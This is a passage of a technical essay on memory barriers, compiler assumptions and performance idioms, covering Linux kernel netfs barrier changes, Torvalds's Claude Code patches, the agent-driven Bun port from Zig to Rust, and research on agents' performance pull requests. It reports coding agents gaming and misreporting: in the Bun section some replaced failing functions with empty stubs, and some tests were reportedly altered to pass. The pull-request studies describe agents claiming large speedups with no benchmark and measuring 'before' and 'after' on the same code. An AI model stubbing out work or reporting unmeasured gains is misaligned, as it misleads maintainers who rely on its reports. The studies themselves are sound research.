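WRITE_ONCE(ready, 1);      r1 = READ_ONCE(data);
```

If B reads 1 from the flag, it should find 42 in `data`. On Arm it can find 0 because A's two writes go to different addresses, and the processor may make the write to the flag visible to other cores before the write to `data`. B can also find 0 if it fetches `data` before it has the value of the flag. x86 processors keep A's two writes in order, and B's two reads as well.

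In the second program, each core writes one variable and reads the other:

```c
/* core A */               /* core B */
WRITE_ONCE(x, 1);          WRITE_ONCE(y, 1);
r0 = READ_ONCE(y);         r1 = READ_ONCE(x);
```

Suppose two variables start at 0, and two cores each write 1 to a different variable and then read the other one. On x86 and Arm, both cores can read 0, even though it seems that whichever reads last should get the other's 1. This happens because a core puts each write in a small queue, the store buffer, and continues with later instructions before the write reaches the other cores. Both cores can therefore read the old zeros while the two 1s are still in the queues. Some locks use this pattern, with each thread setting a flag to request entry and then checking the other thread's flag. If both threads read 0, they both enter the code that the lock is supposed to protect.

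| Program | Result | x86, no barriers | Arm, no barriers | Either, with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and flag | flag 0, data 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| | flag 0, data 42 | possible | possible | possible |
| | flag 1, data 42 | possible | possible | possible |
| | **flag 1, data 0** | **impossible** | **possible** | **impossible** |
| Write one, read the other | A reads 0, B reads 1 | possible | possible | possible |
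| | A reads 1, B reads 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| | both read 1 | possible | possible | possible |
| | **both read 0** | **possible** | **possible** | **impossible** |

The barriers in the last column must be the right kind, and both cores need them. The first program needs a write barrier between A's writes (`smp_wmb()` in the kernel) and a read barrier between B's reads (`smp_rmb()`). Removing either one brings the bad result back on Arm. A release (a write that stays after everything before it) and an acquire (a read that stays before everything after it) have the same effect. None of these orders a write before a later read, so the second program needs the slower full barrier, `smp_mb()`, on each core.

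An agent might delete the read barrier from the first program and run the tests on an Intel or AMD machine. The kernel's `smp_rmb()` and `smp_wmb()` produce no instruction there, because x86 already keeps these accesses in order. They only stop the compiler from moving memory accesses across them, and `READ_ONCE` and `WRITE_ONCE` already stop it from reordering the four accesses. The compiler can therefore produce identical machine code with and without the barrier. When it does, neither testing on x86 nor comparing the x86 machine code can reveal the deletion.

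Code that uses ordinary variables instead of marked accesses isn't safe even on x86. Su and Colvin note that a C compiler may reorder the accesses, whatever the processor does.

### A barrier that adds zero to an unused variable

On a processor that does allow the bad result, it may still be rare. In July 2025 Puranjay Mohan tested the second program on an Armv8 machine as part of his work on BPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Mohan, in *A tool to verify the BPF memory model*, ran it 41 million times with a full barrier on each side, so the two cores should never both have read 0. They did so 4,545 times. The barrier wasn't working, and a single added word repaired it:

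```c
unsigned long val;             /* broken   */
volatile unsigned long val;    /* repaired */

__sync_fetch_and_add(&val, 0);
```

| Core A read | Core B read | Broken barrier | Repaired barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,545 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 20,403,742 | 19,657,569 |
| 1 | 0 | 20,591,700 | 20,227,574 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 1,114,857 |

The atomic addition is the barrier here, though it looks like leftover code because it adds zero to a variable that nobody reads. According to *Atomic Types* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's fully ordered `atomic_fetch_add()` is equivalent to an unordered addition with a full barrier before and after it. Mohan's program didn't use the old value that the addition returned, so the compiler had presumably substituted a faster addition without the ordering until `volatile` prevented it.

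This example involved a compiler and human-written code, but an agent could easily undo the repair, because the usual advice is that a local variable doesn't need `volatile`. The checker that Ferrão and colleagues gave their students treats a `volatile` local variable as an error.

With the broken barrier, the forbidden result appeared about once in 9,000 runs. If the runs are independent, a test that repeats the program 1,000 times will miss the fault about nine times in ten, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 27,000 repetitions. The program was designed to make two cores access memory at nearly the same time, whereas in ordinary software the same accesses may come close enough together to trigger the fault only a few times a day.

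### The netfs read barrier

Testing doesn't reliably show whether a barrier is needed, so kernel developers who want to remove one have to argue that it is unnecessary. A short exchange in December 2024 is an example, though no one has reported that a coding agent was involved.

netfs is a library that several of the kernel's network file systems share. One of its functions sends data to a server, sleeps until another thread clears an "in progress" flag, and then reads whether there was an error and how many bytes went through. With shortened names, the code looked like this:

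```c
wait_on_bit(&req->flags, IN_PROGRESS, UNINTERRUPTIBLE);
smp_rmb();    /* fetch the results only after the flag */
err = req->error;
```

This works like the data-and-flag program, except that clearing the flag, rather than setting it, signals that the data is ready. If the processor read `error` too early, the kernel could report success for a write that had failed.

The developer Zilin Guan noticed that a second netfs function did the same wait and read the same field without a barrier. Guan asked the kernel mailing list whether the first function's barrier was unnecessary or the second function was missing one (Guan, 2024, *inconsistent use of smp_mb()*). Mateusz Guzik replied that the barrier was redundant (Guzik, 2024, *inconsistent use of smp_mb()*). According to its comment, `wait_on_bit` guarantees acquire ordering whenever it returns because the flag is clear. A signal can make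 it return early without that guarantee, but Guzik could rule this out because both netfs functions use an uninterruptible wait.

Guan then traced the barrier to a rewrite of how netfs writes data back to the server, and concluded that the barrier had not been added to fix a particular reordering problem. On 7 December, Guan (2024) proposed deleting the line from *fs/netfs*.

Three hours later another developer, Akira Yokosawa, objected, asking whether Guan was sure. Yokosawa (2024), in *fs/netfs*, quoted the kernel's main document on memory barriers, which warns that sleeping and waking don't by themselves order the flag and the data. The document's example of correct code has an `smp_rmb()` in the same place where Guan wanted to delete one.

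David Howells, who wrote much of netfs, answered the same morning with the current source of `wait_on_bit`. The function now begins by testing the flag with an acquire, so later reads can't move ahead of the test. If the flag is clear, it returns at once. Otherwise it calls a second function to wait. The source Howells quoted therefore shows the ordering only for a flag that is already clear. If the thread has to sleep, the guarantee depends on code inside the second function, but the comment Guzik had quoted covers that case too. Yokosawa accepted the answer and agreed with Howells that the documentation was out of date. Yokosawa also found that the comments describing the newer behaviour weren't part of the published documentation.

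Howells added the patch to his own series as *netfs* (Guan, 2024), and Yokosawa, who had raised the objection, approved it three days later. The kernel developer Christian Brauner then committed Guan's patch, which only deletes one line.

The deletion was right, but Guan's original commit message didn't establish that. The deletion was safe only if the reads of `error` and the byte count were guaranteed to come after the read of the flag. Guan instead argued that `wait_on_bit` already contains a barrier that makes the flag's update visible before the function returns. That visibility was never in doubt, because the thread was waiting for the flag. A model could write an equally fluent message for a deletion that breaks the program.

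To justify removing a barrier, a developer has to identify which accesses it keeps in order and what else will keep them in order once it is gone. The developer has to establish this from the current code. In this case the official documentation was misleading, and the similar function nearby proved nothing by itself because it could have been the faulty one. The replacement guarantee also has to hold on every processor the kernel supports and on every path through the code, which is why the uninterruptible wait mattered. The barrier's history helps only a little, because an author who had no specific bug in mind may still have been right to add it.

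Nobody in the thread posted test results, which is reasonable because a test could have settled little. Nobody posted timings either, although the barrier "incurs unnecessary overhead" according to the commit message. On x86 the barrier compiles to no instruction, so removing it saves no instructions. On Arm, removing it saves one instruction after a wait for a network server. The better reason for the change is that readers no longer have to wonder why the two functions differ.

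Guzik makes a similar argument in *vfs* for removing another barrier, a full one that runs when a program opens a file for writing, just before a check that matters only if the kernel includes a certain optional feature. Without the feature, the compiler can delete the check but has to keep the barrier. Guzik argued that the barrier could be deleted because the two values it kept consistent already had the synchronisation they needed.

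### Barriers missing from similar code

The same review of netfs also uncovered the opposite mistake, a missing barrier, which Howells added in *netfs*, the commit immediately after Guan's. The thread that finishes the work clears a flag and then wakes any sleeping threads. Without a barrier between those steps, it can check for sleepers before its change to the flag reaches the other cores. Meanwhile, a thread about to sleep adds itself to the queue and then checks the flag. As in the second litmus test, each thread can miss the other's write. The finishing thread then wakes nobody, and the other goes to sleep with no thread left to wake it.

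On x86, the instruction that clears the flag normally acts as a full barrier, so the omission would probably never have caused trouble there.

Howells (2025) later made the ordering harder to forget by adding helper functions to *netfs* that test the flag with an acquire, and using them in place of plain tests in several files. In one of those places, an older `smp_rmb()` still follows the new test. It looks redundant for the same reason as the one Guan removed, but someone would have to check whether it also orders an earlier read.

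In October 2025 Guzik, who had explained why the netfs barrier was unnecessary, found that the kernel's `wait_on_inode()` was missing barriers. This function also sleeps until another thread clears a flag, but it uses a different wait routine. Guzik (2025), in *fs*, added a read barrier after the wait and a write barrier before the flag changes, each with a comment naming the barrier it pairs with, in line with kernel rules. An agent that had learned from Guan's patch that a read barrier after a wait is redundant would be wrong about this function.

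In April 2026, Howells (2026) added more barriers to *netfs*, around a list that two functions read without taking a lock. A thread could find a new entry in the list before seeing that the entry was marked as in progress. The patch writes the pointer to each new entry with a release and reads it with an acquire. Its message links to Sashiko's review of an earlier patch series. Sashiko is an AI system that flags possible bugs in proposed kernel patches.

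### AI systems working on memory ordering

Sashiko's part in the netfs repair suggests that current models know a good deal about this subject. Windows Latest's *Linus Torvalds just joined Microsoft's AI-code club* (2026) reports a claim that the tool, which the Google engineer Roman Gushchin helped build, catches 53.6% of the issues that would otherwise be found only after human reviewers had approved the code. Torvalds has said that it "keeps finding embarrassing bugs", but admits that it also makes more work for maintainers.

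Gladyshev (2026), in *mm*, proposed a faster way to count how many parts of the kernel are using a piece of memory. In June 2026, the AI review found that the proposal had a subtle timing bug called an ABA race, in which a value changes and then changes back, so code that compares it before and after detects no difference. The race required one thread to stall at a very unlucky moment.

Such reports are anecdotes about finding mistakes in new patches. They don't measure how often models mistake a needed barrier for a redundant one when asked to simplify code, and none describes an agent deleting a barrier or a `volatile` that the program needed. A useful test would include pairs like `wait_on_bit` and `wait_on_inode()`, where the same line is redundant after one call and necessary after the other, so that a model couldn't score well by leaving every barrier alone.

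There is also evidence that an agent can help rewrite synchronisation successfully. In October 2026 Torvalds published eight experimental patches, written mostly by Claude Code. They speed up reads from the page cache, the memory where the kernel keeps recently used file data.

Before copying data out of the cache, the kernel adds one to a counter on the folio (the block of memory that holds the data) to keep the memory from being reused during the copy, and it subtracts one afterwards. When several threads read the same small part of a file, they don't change the data, but every read writes to the counter, so the counter's cache line moves constantly between cores. On Torvalds's laptop, this line accounted for 99.92% of the traffic between cores that his profiling tool recorded, according to TecnoAndroid's *Linus Torvalds scrive patch per il kernel Linux con Claude Code*. Padding can't help,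 because the threads all use the same counter.

Developers had been trying to avoid the counter since at least 2024. One attempt from 2025, *mm/filemap*, copied up to one kilobyte into a temporary buffer, then checked a second counter to see whether the kernel had removed any folio from the file's cache during the copy. When a developer worried that this broke basic assumptions about the cache, Torvalds (2025) replied in *mm/filemap* that the existing code was much more subtle, since it may increment the count on memory that the kernel has already reallocated. However, Clubic's *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* explains that checks after the copy could miss a folio that the kernel had freed and then put back in the same position.

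The new patches remove the cause of that race. When a folio leaves the cache, the kernel uses its existing read-copy-update (RCU) mechanism to wait until every read that might still be using the folio has finished, and only then reuses the memory. A reader can therefore copy the data straight to its destination without touching the counter. In effect, the patches meet the same requirement as Guan's one-line deletion, because they remove one protection only after providing another.

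Linuxiac, a Linux news site, gives the results for repeated 16-byte reads from one file:

| Threads | Reads per second, before | Reads per second, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 million | nearly 9 million |
| 4, on separate cores | 9 to 12 million | 25 to 26 million |
| 8 | about 10 million | 30 to 33 million |

With the old code, going from one thread to eight barely increased the total. TecnoAndroid reports that the time the kernel spent on each read fell from about 2,950 clock cycles to 725 with eight threads, and from about 453 to 408 with one. The small gain for a single thread comes from skipping two atomic operations, which take time even when no other core is accessing the counter.

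Torvalds took these measurements on a four-core laptop with some security protections switched off, using a workload chosen to provoke the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold gain in a synthetic benchmark and says Torvalds expects no real workload to gain as much. The article doesn't explain why its number differs from the threefold figures on the laptop.

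The patches also have drawbacks. Memory that leaves the cache stays unavailable until the wait is over, which could matter when a machine is short of memory. Torvalds described this as the least settled part of the work. Reads become slower if the destination is a page of memory that the program hasn't used yet, because the fast path fails and the kernel has to start again with the old path.

Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Working On A Hefty Linux Kernel Improvement With Claude Code* quotes Torvalds as saying that Claude Code produced the code, the test programs, a review of the open problems and the first draft of the description, all "under my direction", and that he ran the measurements himself. He had written his own draft solution in early 2024 and had used it on his laptop since. Unlike an agent that comes across an unfamiliar counter while tidying a file, Claude Code therefore had an expert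 who knew the problem, had already tried to solve it and could recognise a bad answer.

A week later, the Meta engineer Kiryl Shutsemau published a reworked version. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds' AI Code Improved* reports that he tested it with 64 threads on an AMD Threadripper processor, on three file systems and directly on a storage device, with the security protections on and off. He again found large gains, which answers some of the doubts about the laptop figures. He still presented the patches as a request for comments, with parts of the design undecided. Phoronix's *539 MM Patches Merged For Linux 7.4 From Optimizations To More DAMON* doesn't list the work among that release's memory-management changes, though a short news report could have left it out.

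The same weekend Torvalds's patches appeared, he also used a language model for work much closer to tidying. A developer had reported a bug in the kernel's `assoc_array` library and sent a fix, but Torvalds found the code too obscure to follow. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* reports that he had the model help split up the largest functions, then ran the result through a test harness outside the kernel. This confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more, all of which had been there since 2013.

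In this case, a rewrite for readability made the code more correct, and the model's changes came with new tests. But `assoc_array` lets some threads read the array while another modifies it, so its correctness depends on memory ordering as well as logic. A harness that performs one operation at a time can find logic errors but would not detect a missing barrier.

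## A large port that was told to preserve structure

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner directed coding agents to port all of Bun, his program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Zig is a low-level language similar to C. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he was tired of memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. Safe Rust turns many of these into compiler errors. For the rewrite, he ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time, which would have cost about $165,000 in total at Anthropic's public prices.

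### How the port worked

Sumner wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig, with the same architecture and performance. His team would gradually make it more idiomatic after the first Rust release. Porting first and cleaning up later protects performance idioms, because an agent doing a mechanical port has no reason to tidy an odd line, and a reviewer can compare the two versions side by side.

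He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map Zig's patterns to Rust's, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out which part of the program owned the memory behind each pointer. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

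The reviewing agents didn't see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious errors this way. One was in Rust code that compiled and looked plausible. It used a library to schedule the closing of a connection but freed the connection's memory immediately.

When the agents moved on to fixing compiler errors, some replaced the failing functions with empty stubs, and some wrote long comments defending workarounds. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers: if a workaround needs a paragraph-long comment to justify it, "the code is wrong — fix the code." He reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

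That rule works well against stubs, but it would be risky for performance idioms, because explaining why a memory barrier is necessary can easily take a paragraph. Even Bun's merged code has a six-line comment explaining an unusual choice of reference type.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the suite passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

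Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. At least one change was reasonable. The test checked for an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less stack space and could read the file.

A more important gap is that the agents relied on the existing tests and did no differential testing of the Zig and Rust versions, according to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026). michaellady, a GitHub user, analysed the port with help from AI agents and checked many of the findings against the merged code.

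### What the guide preserved and what it simplified

A commit just before the merge deleted the porting guide from the repository, but michaellady published a copy. ice-ice-bear (2026), in *Bun Is Being Ported From Zig to Rust*, had described many of the same rules a week earlier. The guide preserved some performance idioms and deliberately simplified others:

| In the Zig version | In the first Rust draft |
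|---|---|
| Wrapping addition, `a +% b` | `a.wrapping_add(b)` |
| String search with vector instructions, through C++ | a call to the same C++ code |
| Structure packed into the bits of one integer | an integer with the fields in the same order |
| Append without checking for free space | ordinary `push`, marked for benchmarking |
| Small buffer on the stack, with the heap as a fallback | heap only, marked for benchmarking |
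| Separate compiled copy of a function for each option | in some cases one copy that checks the option as it runs, marked for benchmarking |

Deliberate wraparound was much easier to preserve here than in translations from C. Zig programmers write `+%` for addition that should wrap and `+` for addition that shouldn't, so the agents didn't have to guess which was intended. The guide warned against using Rust's plain `+` for wrapping addition, because it panics on overflow in debug builds. Zig also has separate operations for truncating an integer and for converting one that should already fit the new type. The guide kept these separate and included a run-time check for the conversion.

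It also required the agents to keep an old variant of the Wyhash hash function. Bun stores the function's results in files on disk, so switching to the newer variant would have invalidated existing files.

The vector code, which processes many bytes with one instruction, survived because nobody translated it. The Rust version finds a character in a string by calling the same C++ routine as the Zig version. The guide prohibited replacing such routines in hot paths with the usual Rust libraries.

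For structures shared with C or C++, the agents had to tell the Rust compiler to keep the fields in their written order, since it may otherwise rearrange them. michaellady found 148 compile-time assertions in the merged code, some of which check the size of a type. One makes the build fail if the data in a node of Bun's syntax tree isn't exactly 16 bytes, and its comment warns programmers not to increase the size. A 64-byte cache line holds four of these, but it would hold only two whole ones if each grew to 24 bytes.

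The guide had conflicting rules for tagged pointers, which store a small type number in the unused bits of a 64-bit address. One rule told agents to store the number separately, which doubles the size from 8 bytes to 16, and described the overhead as negligible. Another required the 8-byte form because the program stores these pointers in arrays and hashes them, so an agent could use either form and still be following one of the guide's rules.

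For the last three rows of the table, the agents had to write the plain Rust form and leave a comment beginning `PERF(port)`, so that someone could find and benchmark each case later. This is a sensible way to simplify an idiom because it records what was lost. It works only if someone runs the benchmarks, and neither Sumner nor michaellady reports how many of these comments anyone followed up on.

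Some simplification probably helped. Late in the port, the agents replaced many specialised copies of functions in the JavaScript parser and printer with ordinary run-time options. Sumner says the Zig code had overused compile-time specialisation, and that the port initially made the program 3.8 to 6.8 MB smaller, depending on the platform. Removing many local optimisations can leave more of the instruction cache for other code, as with Duff's device.

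### A faithful translation that changed what the compiler could assume

Zig's compiler has to allow for two pointers referring to the same object. Rust's compiler assumes that no other code will access an object while a `&mut` reference to it is in use. Translating a Zig pointer as `&mut` therefore looks faithful but adds an assumption that the original code may not satisfy.

Bun broke the promise in many places. A native function would call some JavaScript, which could call back into Bun and change the same object through another pointer. This simplified loop waits for such a change:

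```rust
while !*done { run_events(); }              /* as written  */
if !*done { loop { run_events(); } }        /* as compiled */
```

`done` was a `&mut` reference, so the compiler assumed that `run_events` couldn't change it and generated code that checked it only once, as in the earlier loop that waits for a device without `volatile`.

In other places the compiler kept an old count of how many parts of the program were using an object. Suppose the count is 3. Bun raises it to 4 before calling JavaScript, the JavaScript raises it to 5, and Bun should then lower it to 4. The compiled code instead wrote back the original 3, so Bun might later free the object while something was still using it.

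After finding one bug of this kind, Bun's agents searched for more. They listed 277 suspicious places, and reviewing agents narrowed these to 73. The agents then read the compiled x86-64 machine code and confirmed that 23 of the 73 used an out-of-date value. Another 46 broke Rust's rules but happened to work. The agents couldn't check the remaining four, which were Windows code.

The developers changed the generated code so that most native functions called from JavaScript no longer receive a `&mut` reference. In several other places they added a line like this:

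```rust
let this: *mut Self = black_box(ptr::from_mut(self));
```

`black_box` returns its argument unchanged, so the line looks like a roundabout way to copy a pointer. It actually makes the compiler assume that other code may change the object. An agent could easily remove it as clutter, and the tests might still pass, since they had missed most of these bugs.

Two days after the merge, michaellady found that 22 of the 23 confirmed errors had been fixed. The one still unfixed was in a function that reads encrypted network data, although the three similar functions beside it already had the extra line.

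### An assertion that did some of the work

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. None of the four he describes in detail involves wraparound or vector code, which suggests that the guide's rules for those worked. But a list of bugs would probably not include functions that only became slower.

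One regression involved an assertion, a check that stops the program if something that should always be true isn't. Shortened, the two versions were:

```text
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == index);         Zig
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);    Rust
```

The code adds a file to the graph that Bun uses to reload changed code in a running web page, and checks that the file is in the expected position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so Zig has to add the file before passing the result to `assert`. Rust skips everything inside `debug_assert!` in a release build, so the released program never added the file. Some React projects then failed with an error when Bun tried to reload a file.

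The guide probably caused this mistake, because it mapped Bun's `assert` directly to `debug_assert!`. That is correct only when the expression inside has no side effect. The safe form separates the two jobs:

```rust
let position = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(position == index);
```

Sumner doesn't explain why the tests missed the bug, but tests of debug builds couldn't have caught it, because those builds worked correctly. The agents seem to have tested release builds too, since one commit adjusted the nested-table test for the smaller stack frames in those builds. Presumably no release-build test used the right sort of React project with a file that went out of date at the right moment.

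An agent could make the same mistake without changing languages. C programmers commonly turn off `assert` in release builds, so moving a function call into an assertion to save a line can remove the call from the released program.

### A block size of 64

Another regression came from a placeholder number. Bun keeps a single shared copy of each long filename it encounters. It stores these copies in a main list and, when that fills up, in overflow blocks. The Zig version made each block a quarter of the main list's size, which came to 2,048 names. The agent that translated this code replaced the calculation with a fixed 64.

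Sumner gives the old limit as 8.4 million names and the new one as 270,272. Both figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

| Names per block | Names in overflow blocks | Total with main list |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8,386,560 | 8,394,752 |
| 64 | 262,080 | 270,272 |

Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered an older bug, an array index one too high, which the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust checks array bounds in release builds, so Bun crashed instead of writing past the end of the array. The Zig releases for Linux and macOS had no such check, but under the old limit few programs, if any, would have reached the faulty line.

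The tests evidently never stored more than 270,272 long filenames in one run. Below that number, both versions return the same names. A speed test would probably have missed the problem too. For 100,000 names, the Zig version needs 45 overflow blocks and the Rust version needs 1,435. But allocating the extra blocks takes very little time compared with reading that many files.

The agent had said in a comment that 64 was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real value. But michaellady counted 3,376 comments marked `TODO(port)` in the merged code, and one more temporary value is easy to miss among that many. A compile-time assertion that the block size equals a quarter of the list would have stopped the build.

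A third regression left behind a new bit hack. Bun sometimes reads bytes as 16-bit units, two at a time. The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust function that replaced it panicked. The repair rounds the length down to an even number:

```rust
&buf[..buf.len() & !1]
```

`!1` has every bit set except the lowest, so a length of 7 becomes 6. If an agent later simplified this to `buf`, the code would still work for every input of even length.

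### What the speed figures measure

Sumner compared the last Zig release with a preview of the Rust version on a Linux server:

| Benchmark | Zig version | Rust version | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's own web server, requests per second | 169,600 | 177,700 | 4.8% |
| Express web server, requests per second | 64,500 | 66,600 | 3.2% |
| Next.js build | 13.62 s | 13.03 s | 4.5% |
| Vite build | 1.69 s | 1.65 s | 2.2% |

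The other four benchmarks improved by 2.8% to 4.8%. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model that did the port, so he has an interest in good results. The gains are modest and he describes how he measured them, so they are believable as overall figures.

They don't show how well individual performance idioms survived. The Rust build also introduced link-time optimisation across languages, which lets the compiler copy a small C++ function into the Rust code that calls it and avoid the overhead of the call. Suppose this cut a program's running time from 100 seconds to 94, and damaged idioms added two seconds. The program would finish in 96 seconds, so the port would look like a success.

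The Rust version, however, does extra work on bounds checks that the Zig releases for Linux left out. The benchmarks also run a lot of code that the agents never translated. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun uses existing C and C++ libraries to run JavaScript and serve web requests. The servers in the web benchmarks returned only a short greeting, so they probably spent much of their time in those libraries.

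Sumner also reports that Anthropic's Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after it switched to the Rust version, with the median startup time falling from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun in it. This supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the port, but not the reported startup times.

### Later releases and the move to idiomatic Rust

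The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August 2026. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it starts 50% faster on Linux and uses up to 35% less memory. Four Signals (2026) cites a separate benchmark with an even larger gain, in which a script's startup time fell from 10.5 to 4.2 milliseconds, and credits the rewrite. But the release also contained months of other work, including more than 2,900 fixes. The gains in July were much smaller, so most of the August gain probably came from something other than the change of language.

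The evidence for lower memory use is stronger. In a test by Bun, a Next.js server left idle after a busy period used 1,303 MB in the last Zig version, 222 MB in version 1.4.0 and 142 MB in 1.4.1. Prisma, which hosts databases and applications, investigated a memory leak by running the same script on the last Zig release and the Rust preview. It has since put the Rust version into production. These results concern leaks and stability, which were Sumner's reasons for the port. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same low-level function in both languages.

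Such a comparison gets harder with every release, because the Rust code keeps moving away from the Zig. Version 1.4.3, announced in October, fixed another 166 issues and included more performance work (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Agents make most of these changes. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) reports about 15,800 commits from the project's bot in one month and 790 from Sumner. Sumner has said that most proposed changes now come from Claude prompting Claude.

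The performance idioms that survived the port will be at greater risk when agents start rewriting the code as idiomatic Rust. In July about 4% of the Rust was inside `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks, and Sumner expects that share to fall. Idiomatic Rust usually uses a `&mut` reference instead of a raw pointer, but making that change in some of these functions would bring back the out-of-date values.

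Reviewers will also have less to compare the cleanup against, because the new code is supposed to look different from the Zig. During the port, such a difference was a reason to suspect a mistake. The last Zig release is still available, so the team could run both versions on the same inputs and time the functions marked `PERF(port)` before an agent rewrites them again.

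## What agents' pull requests show about measurement

Agents work in public on Bun and many other projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers share code. To change a project, a person or an agent submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change and usually a description of its purpose. Several groups of researchers have read agents' pull requests to find out how often agents measure a program's speed when they try to make it faster. Because these pull requests were attempts to speed up code, they are only indirect evidence about agents that tidy it.

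### How often agents report a measurement

The pilot study *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 324 agent and 83 human pull requests that aimed to improve performance. All came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub that ran to August 2025. The study excluded 50 requests that made no meaningful difference to performance, 44 of them by agents. Of the rest, 128 of the agents' 280 (45.7%) and 49 of the humans' 77 (63.6%) gave some evidence for the improvement.

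"Evidence" here can be a benchmark, a profile of where the program spends its time, or an argument from reading the code. Agents relied mostly on argument. Argument can be enough for a change like replacing repeated string concatenation with a buffer, which clearly avoids recopying the same characters. It is much weaker support for a change whose effect depends on the processor or the data, such as replacing a branch with a mask. One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup in its pull request description but included no benchmark code.

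*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same group's pilot comparison on a larger scale. It used 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests from the same set of projects, matched by week from December 2024 to June 2026. In the pilot, the human requests came from more popular projects than the agent requests.

| | Agents, pilot | Humans, pilot | Agents, extension | Humans, extension |
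|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave any evidence | 45.7% | 63.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of these, relied mainly on argument | 67.2% | 44.9% | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of these, relied mainly on benchmarks | 25% | 49% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Relied mainly on benchmarks, as a share of all requests | 11% | 31% | 37% | 46% |

The last row combines the others and is the most direct answer to the question. In the larger study, about six in ten of the agents' pull requests and more than half of the humans' did not rely on a benchmark.

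Agents relied more on benchmarks as the study went on. Among pull requests that gave evidence in the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of those by agents and 49.4% of those by humans. A year later, the figures were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for humans.

Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers labelled the pull requests. In the first half of the extension, which covers the same period as the pilot, 69.5% of agent requests gave evidence, compared with 45.7% in the pilot. The two studies used different language models to label requests, and only 134 of the pilot's 324 agent requests are in the extension's larger sample. The comparison between agents and humans within each study is therefore more reliable than the change from one study to the next.

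A reported benchmark may also be wrong or invented. Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code, and they note that agents may have learned to imitate how people report benchmarks. Only about half of the pull requests with evidence gave a figure for speed, memory or anything similar, whether an agent or a human had written them. Requests were especially likely to omit drawbacks. Of 96 requests that added caching or buffering and reported a gain in speed, only 17 also reported using more memory, although a cache nearly always uses more.

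In this sample, 290 pull requests simplified code, for instance by removing dead code or repeated work, and presented this as a performance improvement. These are the requests closest to tidying. Agents gave both evidence and a figure in 37.8% of theirs, and humans in 25.2%. Humans gave figures much less often for these simplifications than for their other performance changes, perhaps because the benefit of removing code seems obvious. How often agents gave figures did not clearly differ between the two kinds of change.

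Neither group made much use of loop techniques such as unrolling. In the pilot, these account for 0.7% of the agent requests and none of the human ones. In the extension, they account for four of the 1,049 agent requests that the researchers could classify. Peng and colleagues suggest that people avoid these techniques because they make code harder to read and are easy to get wrong. The figures show that agents seldom write unrolled loops in ordinary projects, but neither study examined how often agents roll existing ones back up.

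### What happened when researchers ran the code

Checking whether the claimed speedups were real requires running the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 pull requests from six agents that had tried to fix performance problems, then tested two small groups of them.

One group was 30 fixes that the projects had rejected even though their descriptions reported a measurement. Seven could not be run, mostly because they needed a live database or a very large build. For the other 23, an agent built the program with and without the fix and ran the same workload three times on each version. A claim held if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a fix claimed to double the speed had to make the program at least 1.5 times as fast.

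Six of the 23 fixes sped up the program as much as claimed, four sped it up by less, and 13 did not speed it up. Of those 13, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described. The median fix made the program only 2% faster.

Some of the failures were large. A fix to the build tool Rsbuild was supposed to make one function two to seven times as fast, but with 1,000 file paths the function took two and a half times as long as before. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The agent that wrote the cache had reported a before-and-after profile, but it took both measurements on the same version of the code.

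These 23 fixes don't give a failure rate for agents in general. The projects had already rejected all of them, and for 16 the testing agent had to invent a workload, which may differ from the one the fix was meant for.

The other group was 30 fixes that projects had accepted. Qi and colleagues tested these more thoroughly, with 12 runs of each version at three input sizes. Only ten of the fixes had promised a specific figure. Eighteen of the 30 delivered a real improvement and matched any figure they had promised, three fell short of their promised figure, six showed no clear gain of 5% or more, and three were slower. The researchers chose the two groups differently and judged them by different rules, so the better result here doesn't show that maintainers can recognise good fixes.

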